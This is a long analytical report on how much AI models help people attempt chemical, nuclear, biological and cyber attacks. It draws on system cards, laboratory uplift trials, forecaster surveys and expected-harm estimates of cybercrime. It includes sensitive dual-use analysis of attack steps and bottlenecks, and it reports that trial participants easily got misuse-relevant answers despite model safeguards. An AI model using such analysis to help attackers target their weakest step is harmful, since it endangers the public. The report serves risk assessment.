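In May 2024 AISI reported that several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its December 2025 report on AI trends found that models were well ahead of such experts in biology and that their performance in chemistry was quickly catching up. These tests measure knowledge and advice, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemists already had plenty of knowledge.

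Anthropic asks experts to judge practical help more directly. It publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, specialists worked with a version that lacked the usual safeguards and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). Two chemistry experts rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

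Three people are too few to resolve such a large disagreement. They may have asked for help with different problems, or the third may have known so much that the answers added nothing. The rest of the card has little more on chemistry, because all five automated tests in this part concern biology. Anthropic has explained that it focused on biological weapons first because of their possible consequences. In an earlier card, it covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks within a single page.

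The company's conclusions therefore cover chemical and biological weapons together, and rest mostly on biological evidence. It uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few specialists needed to develop new ones. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it says it can't be fully confident, and judges that the model has not reached CB-2. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than before and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a description that fits a group like Aum better than a lone beginner.

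The newest model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. OpenAI switched on its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability for *ChatGPT agent*, released in 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), several AI companies have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. These precautions don't show that the models would provide such help, especially with chemical weapons, where companies have run so few tests.

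### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people, mostly through the ordinary explosive, but the contamination could close part of a city for months. The hard part is getting the radioactive material. Authorities license and track strong sources, detectors can reveal them, and the strongest are the most dangerous to handle. In 1987, people in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a medical radiation source without knowing what it was. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

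An attacker needs much less knowledge to make a dirty bomb than a nerve agent, so a chatbot can help less. It might help with the explosive, as it might for any other bomb. No developer seems to have published a test of how much AI helps with radiological weapons specifically.

### Nuclear weapons

The physics of a nuclear bomb stopped being a real barrier long ago. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they had a credible design in about three years. Building a bomb also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have built the industrial plants that make these materials, and international inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for new ones.

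Most of the evidence on how much AI helps people make these weapons is secret. In its 2025 system cards, Anthropic said that it left nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which shared only high-level results with the company. The summary of chemical, biological and autonomy risks in the Mythos 5.1 card has no entry for nuclear weapons.

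In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA experts supplied the warning signs it uses. On a set of invented prompts, it caught about 95% of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%.

A small test can't prove that false alarms are rare enough. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless questions could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of harmless conversations, or 30,000 in every million. When Anthropic used its classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless discussions of the news, which a second check cleared. The test also measured how well the classifier recognises dangerous questions, not how much a user would gain from the answers.

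### Materials or troubleshooting

People who doubt that chatbots matter much for weapons argue that the information is already public and that the real barrier is materials. GAO's finding that the details were "not novel" supports the first point, and the Livermore experiment supports both. Others argue that public instructions were never enough, because things go wrong in practice and people can't learn from a document why their own attempt failed. On this view, attackers lacked an experienced person to correct each mistake, and a chatbot can now fill that role. The Tumbler Ridge conversations and Juelich's interviews are the best evidence that attackers use chatbots this way.

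The second argument depends on the corrections being right. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave overly optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or were guesses. Users who knew how to question it caught more of these errors, while others built on them. Beginners, who most need advice, are therefore the least able to use the model safely, and a mistake in making a nerve agent can kill the maker. Laboratory trials with beginners test this better than expert ratings do, but they have mostly concerned biology.

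Neither information nor materials are a high barrier to making conventional bombs, since the information is public and people can buy some materials legally. Bombings are probably rare mainly because few people want to commit them and many who do are caught or make mistakes. AI can reduce the planning time and some of the mistakes, though the gain looks modest. Materials are a much higher barrier to radiological weapons, and to nuclear weapons for anyone but a state. In a state that can already make nuclear material, engineers may spend years solving practical problems that AI could help with.

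The difficulty of getting materials can keep the risk of an attack small without making AI's help irrelevant, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a group planning a chemical attack has a 10% chance of getting the materials unnoticed, a 20% chance of making a working poison and a 25% chance of releasing it effectively. The chance that the whole plot succeeds is 0.5%. If AI doubled the chances of success at the last two steps, the total would rise to 2%, four times as high, even though the materials were just as hard to get. For a nuclear plot, suppose that the chance of getting the material is one in 100,000 and the chance of building a working bomb from it is 50%. Even perfect advice on building the bomb could only double the total, from one in 200,000 to one in 100,000.

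## Biological weapons

Governments make nuclear weapons very hard to build by guarding nuclear material. They can't guard organisms the same way, because organisms occur in nature and reproduce. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that people with modest resources can grow and alter organisms using common laboratory equipment. Lack of skill is therefore one of the main obstacles for a beginner trying to make a biological weapon. AI advice should help more with a lack of skill than with a lack of nuclear material.

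If a biological weapon spreads a contagious disease, the harm can also extend far beyond the scene of the attack. Some biological weapons are instead poisons that organisms produce, which affect only the people they reach, as chemical weapons do. If each patient with a contagious disease infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and a million in the twentieth. Isolation, vaccines and growing immunity would usually slow an outbreak before then, but it can continue without any further action by the attacker.

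Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are still extremely rare. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in Tokyo, also tried biological weapons and failed.

### Written knowledge and laboratory skill

Scientists publish much of what a biologist needs to know, such as the order of steps in a procedure. Biologists learn the rest by practice, including how to keep a sample free of contamination and how to see that cells are unhealthy, and researchers call this tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting draws on both. A chatbot might help with it as an experienced colleague would, but it can't do the physical work.

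Specialised biological design tools learn from data on genes and proteins, and propose new ones. They could help people who are already skilled make something more harmful than anything found in nature, so they mainly affect how much harm a successful attack would do. Chatbots could increase the number of people who can carry out known steps, which mainly affects the number of attempts and their chance of success.

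### Planning an attack on paper

The first studies with human participants tested planning. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack in teams of three. Some teams used only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Judges scored how likely the plans were to work. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but both differences were small enough to be chance. The plans had serious flaws with or without a chatbot.

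OpenAI ran a similar exercise with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were so weak. The RAND teams also lost time when chatbots refused to answer, a delay that an offender using a model without safeguards would not face. But OpenAI's results suggested that people who already know some biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, and later evidence supports this.

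### Beginners against experts on a computer

By 2025, AI models were beating experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

A model's test score doesn't show what a person can do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet without AI had also been scored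 on four of the sets, and beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

The uplift on these tests is too large to be chance, but the comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. Beginners with AI scored only 28% on the virology test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The study also had just 57 participants. Ten without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 with science and programming skills did the long tasks, typically one each.

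The models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help. On the virology test, recent models scored 55% to 61% alone. Many beginners would therefore have done better by copying the model's answers, which suggests that the study understates how much AI could help a more practised user, at least on written tests.

The safeguards on the models made little difference. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

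### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to do it. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested this by giving ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, three days to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. None of the ten had ever worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

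On the first attempt, three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who worked without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers report that after a second attempt, four of five in the ChatGPT group and three of five in the internet group had succeeded, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to only two of five for the internet group. They also helped participants who were stuck. The pilot is therefore more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of what ChatGPT added.

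Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and AI (77). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

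Participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them equipment, a list of available materials and five tasks, but no instructions for completing them. The tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The middle three were the core of the trial because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

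Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on several other measures:

| Measure | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
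| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Average time taken to do so | About six days less | – |
| Intermediate steps, out of 22, on which the group was ahead | 21 | 1 |

The difference in keeping cells alive fell just short of statistical significance among everyone assigned to a group, but was significant among those who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They ran this combined analysis only after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

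The trial was too small to rule out a real effect on such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. If AI made participants 1.25 times as likely to succeed at each of the three core tasks, as it did for keeping cells alive, their chance of completing all three would almost double, and this trial would probably have missed it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with about 76 people per group and 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

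The trial does make a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, and that surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. These are the median predictions:

| Forecasters | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
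| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate, and they thought the work was easier for beginners than it is. One might expect people who take pride in a difficult skill to overestimate its difficulty instead.

### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The way researchers write the questions explains part of this. TIME quotes Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped build the virology test, describing a typical question. It states which virus and cells the scientist used, under what conditions and for how long, and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. An expert has already picked out the facts that matter. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

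Models also do worse when the questions look more like real work. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an established set of biology problems, requires models to write their own answers and find information in files or published work. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the older set, depending on the model.

Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Among the AI users, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. The AI users' belief that AI was helping fell between weeks two and eight, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

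Lack of hands-on skill explains less of the AI group's failure on the DNA task than the original analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the group's chats and laboratory notebooks. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

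The models often gave participants wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. The analysis covers only the AI group, so it can't show how that group, with better advice, would have compared with the internet group.

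The strong results on written tasks are therefore compatible with the weak ones in the laboratory. In mid-2025, models contained a lot of relevant knowledge, but beginners got only part of it out of them, some of what they got was wrong, and the rest of the work depended on manual skill. Later models could greatly reduce the first two problems without making beginners more skilled with their hands.

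### Models newer than those of mid-2025

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled people in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions better. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. These findings suggest that a repeat of the trial would show more uplift, but they come from tests on a computer, which predicted the results of the last trial badly.

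Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, 7% of the participants given AI would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI and may have overcorrected, and because AI's scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

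The delay is partly due to how quickly companies release new models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to an article by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. The article proposes new trials every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of written biology questions, but a team of four needed more than a year to set it up and run it. The author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

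Companies therefore have to rate the biological risk of new models without this kind of evidence. They could once cite tests on which models did worse than biologists. Now that models do better, those tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

Anthropic's ratings are the most detailed. The company treats recent Claude models as past its threshold for help with known weapons (CB-1) but not its threshold for help with new ones (CB-2). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its newest model has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with fewer.

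Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 against CB-2 partly by having experts use it on difficult research problems. The system card, which thezvi quotes, describes one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Fifteen eight-hour days is 120 hours, so the model apparently saved most of the time.

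The ideas were much less impressive. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work. This is decent evidence that Mythos 5.2 speeds up an expert's reading and calculation but can't yet replace the expert's judgment. The estimated time savings depend on what participants and graders believed would have happened without the model, which people often misjudge.

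MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the rating for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to let third parties develop new tests and make their own risk assessments. It noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Companies gain commercially from a lower rating, so outside checks would make the "not CB-2" judgment easier to trust.

### Biological design tools

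Most of the studies above concern chatbots. Biological design tools work on a similar principle but learn from genetic sequences instead of text, so they can propose sequences that don't occur in nature. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, reported that such tools had helped to write working genomes, the full genetic instructions of an organism, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people and may be useful as medicine.

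Chatbots mostly recombine what scientists have written, but AI tools built for biology can produce something that nobody has written. enikos.gr's Greek report on a *New York Times* analysis describes the worry that future tools could predict which variants of a disease would be more contagious or more deadly. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built for biology improve. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who used one of these tools to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, said that newer versions could help fight cancer but also create new toxins, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

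The tools also need less computing power than a leading chatbot. A fairly small model, trained further on good genetic data, can design working viruses like the Stanford ones, so groups without a large company's budget can build such a model.

For now, design tools probably help a lone beginner very little. They output a sequence, which the user still has to make and test, and many designs fail. States and well-funded groups have the most to gain, because they already have skilled laboratories that can do this work and might want something existing vaccines can't stop.

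Chatbots could make biological design tools easier for beginners to use by explaining how to run them and interpret their results. No published study seems to have measured what beginners can do with a chatbot and a design tool together.

### Rare attackers and small probabilities

People who doubt that AI adds much danger point out that an attacker has to succeed at many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, divides the work into steps that run from finding materials to deploying the weapon, and argues that AI helps substantially only at the start. If there were seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, an attacker would succeed less than 1% of the time. The largest laboratory trial supports this view. More than nine in ten participants failed at a simpler version of a few of these steps, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory.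 Olvera adds that the teams that have historically done this kind of work had decades of experience and institutional backing.

Lack of motive is the other barrier. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely also have the biology training and resources.

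This evidence is strong on current AI but weaker on what happens if AI improves. In Olvera's example, a tool that made one step certain would only double the chance of success, from 0.8% to 1.6%. A tool that raised every step from 50% to 60% would more than triple the chance of success, to 2.8%. Olvera is right that the chance stays low, but the danger also depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded.

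Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a former biologist, has warned that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if a powerful AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually do it. On this view, attacks are rare both because few people want to carry them out and because those few lack the ability. Donoughe told TIME that lack of access to the right expertise is a major reason past attempts failed. If so, AI could increase the number of successful attacks even if no one became more violent.

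Some evidence for this side comes from people who test chatbots for AI companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the *New York Times* that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn’t thought to ask it" about a hypothetical attack. According to SFist, the companies replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. Relman can judge whether the advice was alarming, but he didn't test whether a beginner could have followed it, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that one could. Amodei's argument also depends on AI making an attack easy, which no study has yet shown for any model.

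In a survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to complete the core tasks, the median would be 0.7%. The forecasters thus expect such a gain to roughly double the risk, which implies that they think barriers such as motive, organisation and release would remain.

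Even small changes in probability matter. If a qualifying outbreak killed 100,000 people, raising its annual probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would add 400 expected deaths a year. If it killed ten million, the same increase would add 40,000. The forecasts are uncertain, though. A quarter of the forecasters put the original risk at 0.005% or lower, while another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

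Both sides mostly argue about beginners, but the first people AI helps to do something new in biology may be trained biologists. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn disease-causing organisms into weapons. Some requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr. Such laboratories would have equipment and skilled staff, so little can be inferred about them from the results from undergraduates in Massachusetts. A laboratory trial with expert teams would fill this gap, but a METR author expects it to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is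 harder to define than success at a known procedure.

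## Estimating where AI adds the most harm

Researchers measure AI's help in units that are hard to compare, such as clicks on an email, steps through a simulated network or cells kept alive. To work out which crimes AI worsens most, they have to convert these results into a common unit, usually dollars or deaths per year. They generally do this with the expected-harm formula, multiplying estimates of the number of offenders, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.

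Because the four factors are multiplied together, expected harm would roughly double if AI raised each of them by only 20% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07).

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The chance of success is often the hardest factor to estimate, because it is the product of the chances at every step. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises one step to 90%, the attack succeeds 5.6% of the time. If AI raises all five to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time.

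The weakest step in an attack, known as the bottleneck, leaves the most room for improvement. If an attack needs five steps, and four work 90% of the time while the fifth works 1% of the time, it succeeds about 0.7% of the time. Perfecting the four good steps raises that to only 1%, but getting the weak step to work 50% of the time raises it to 33%. So a model can do very well on tests of most of the skills an attack needs and add almost nothing to the danger, while a later model that is only slightly better overall can add a great deal if it helps with the weak step.

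Each percentage in this calculation should be the chance of passing a step for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass any step 90% of the time, and half are beginners who pass any step 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 50% across all attackers, and multiplying that over five steps gives a 3.1% chance of success. But the group as a whole would succeed about 30% of the time, because nine in ten of those who reach the second step are experts.

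### Nine hacking scenarios

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They first estimated the four factors for attacks carried out without AI, using incident data from police, government agencies and security companies, and had a specialist review each baseline.

They then linked the factors to scores on two tests, the Cybench hacking puzzles and the real software flaws in BountyBench. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate factors such as how often attackers would get in, or how many gangs would try, if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. A program then drew random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

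Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against a small company, which took 50 estimates each per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the model's figures for implausible values. These are the results for AI at its October 2025 level:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm compared with no AI |
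|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and posing as a boss or supplier | Higher, by the most of the nine |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
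| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage by a leading state | Lower |

The two falls are probably not real. The simulated experts said that AI tools of the time would slow down skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, but attackers that capable would mostly stop using a tool that made them less effective. The researchers trace part of the fall to the method. The baseline ranges often included a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace these ranges with narrower, more even ones. Removing the high values lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same.

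The rise for phishing, the study's largest effect, fits experiments in which AI wrote convincing emails for a few cents each. But it has the weakest link to the test scores, because neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive anyone, and Murray and colleagues say they lacked a suitable test of this. The simulated experts were in effect relying on their general knowledge of what language models can do.

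The human experts expected far more harm than the simulated ones in the one scenario that both judged, and their estimates of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. If the human experts were right, the estimates for the eight scenarios that relied on the model alone are probably too low as well.

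The human estimates have problems too. A few very high ones pulled up the average, one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### More attacks, better attacks and bigger targets

Murray and colleagues also estimated each kind of uplift separately. Volume uplift, the rise in the number of attacks, was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, both of which need little skill. The number of attempts per attacker was not the factor that changed most in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who tried more often would run short of infrastructure or attract police attention. This reasoning looks less convincing after the ARTEX campaigns of 2026, in which seven suspects in South Korea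 apparently stole from more than 90 organisations.

The chance of success rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were data theft with bought passwords and top-level espionage. AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

The evidence of target uplift was mixed. In the model, more ransomware gangs attacked small companies, but hardly any more attacked large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers aiming at large sites grew faster than the number aiming at small ones, but successful attacks on large sites grew more slowly. On these estimates, AI encourages some attackers to choose larger targets without making their attacks much more likely to succeed.

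In the table, the weakest attackers gained most from AI and the strongest apparently lost, but the scenarios in between don't follow that order. The table therefore doesn't show that AI generally helps weaker attackers more. Weak attackers may gain a lot because AI supplies skills they lack, and strong ones because they have the money, access and judgment to use a good tool fully. These effects can easily cancel out.

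### Models since October 2025

The October 2025 estimates assume an AI that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have since done far better on hacking tests.

Murray and colleagues also estimated harm for an AI that could reliably solve everything in both tests, and the totals were considerably higher. In the scenario of sabotage at a large infrastructure site, the simulated experts judged that AI at the October level could give no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that solved both tests probably could. Today's models are closer to the second case, so the higher estimates are now the better guide. They could still be too low, because the tests can't measure abilities beyond their hardest tasks, or too high, because the study left out any improvement in defences, including defenders' own use of AI.

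The study chose its tests partly because models still had room to improve on them. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench for their own calculation because the best score was about 93%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus about the risks to the pace of change. Collecting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so the models assessed can be out of date by the time a study is published.

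### The yearly cost of cybercrime

A percentage rise in harm is hard to interpret without a baseline. Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates and put the cost at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure includes online fraud as well as hacking.

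The estimate has three parts. The first, about $200 billion, is the cost to businesses and public bodies. It starts from a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, in which 43% reported a breach or attack within a year and 16% of those suffered a consequence such as lost money or files. For that 16%, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 per business when spread across the whole survey. The researchers tripled this to cover other incidents, then multiplied it by 1.4 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

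The second part, also about $200 billion, is what individuals lose, scaled up from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The third is $100 billion of spending on defence, which is half of the roughly $200 billion the world spends on cybersecurity each year. The researchers left out the other half because they assumed it pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the first part already includes.

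The tripling is a guess. Businesses that reported a breach had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst breach cost anything, the business figure would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 cost the same, it would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers think the true figure is nearer the low end because a company's worst breach probably accounts for much of its losses.

Lukosiute and colleagues' review is still useful because it rules out some much larger figures. RAND's 2018 models reached $22.5 trillion, about 22% of the world economy, by assuming that every company in an industry would lose the same share of its revenue as the victims of unusually severe attacks. Losses reported to the FBI, which were $16.6 billion in 2024, give a more plausible estimate. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, and other countries lose the same share of their economies as the US, the worldwide total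 is about $630 billion. If victims report 90%, it is about $70 billion.

With a baseline of $500 billion a year, AI would add $100 billion by raising cybercrime 20%, $10 billion by raising it 2%, and $1 billion by raising it 0.2%. None of these increases would stand out in the loss data, since losses reported to the FBI rose much faster than 20% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the jobs that fraud gangs fill. A large drop in the number of typists scam compounds need would be better evidence than a change in total losses.

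A large baseline also makes almost any tool look dangerous. The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* points out that if cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, a tool that made attackers just 1% more productive would do over $10 billion of harm a year, and asks whether the same logic would justify banning useful improvements to ordinary software. This is a good objection to judging a tool by the dollar figure alone, because better software helps criminals a little and everyone else a lot, and the calculation counts only the criminals. It is a weaker objection to the estimates themselves, since the extra $10 billion in losses would be real even if the tool were worth having. A decision about a particular model has to subtract the harm it helps defenders prevent, and compare the model with what criminals could already use.

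### An estimate of $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues combined the $500 billion baseline with the four-factor method in July 2026. They divided the baseline among ten types of attack and estimated how much harm a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add in a year. For phishing and account theft, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed. That is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion of added harm. Grouped by the skill of the attacker, their results are:

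| Attacks, from least to most skilled | Without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 17% |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 12% |
| Unknown flaws used against well-defended organisations, and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.4% |
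| Disruption of infrastructure and attacks on a national scale | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

In these figures, AI adds by far the most harm at the low-skill end, but this pattern mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions. They chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates as illustrations, and divided up the baseline so that it would sum to $500 billion.

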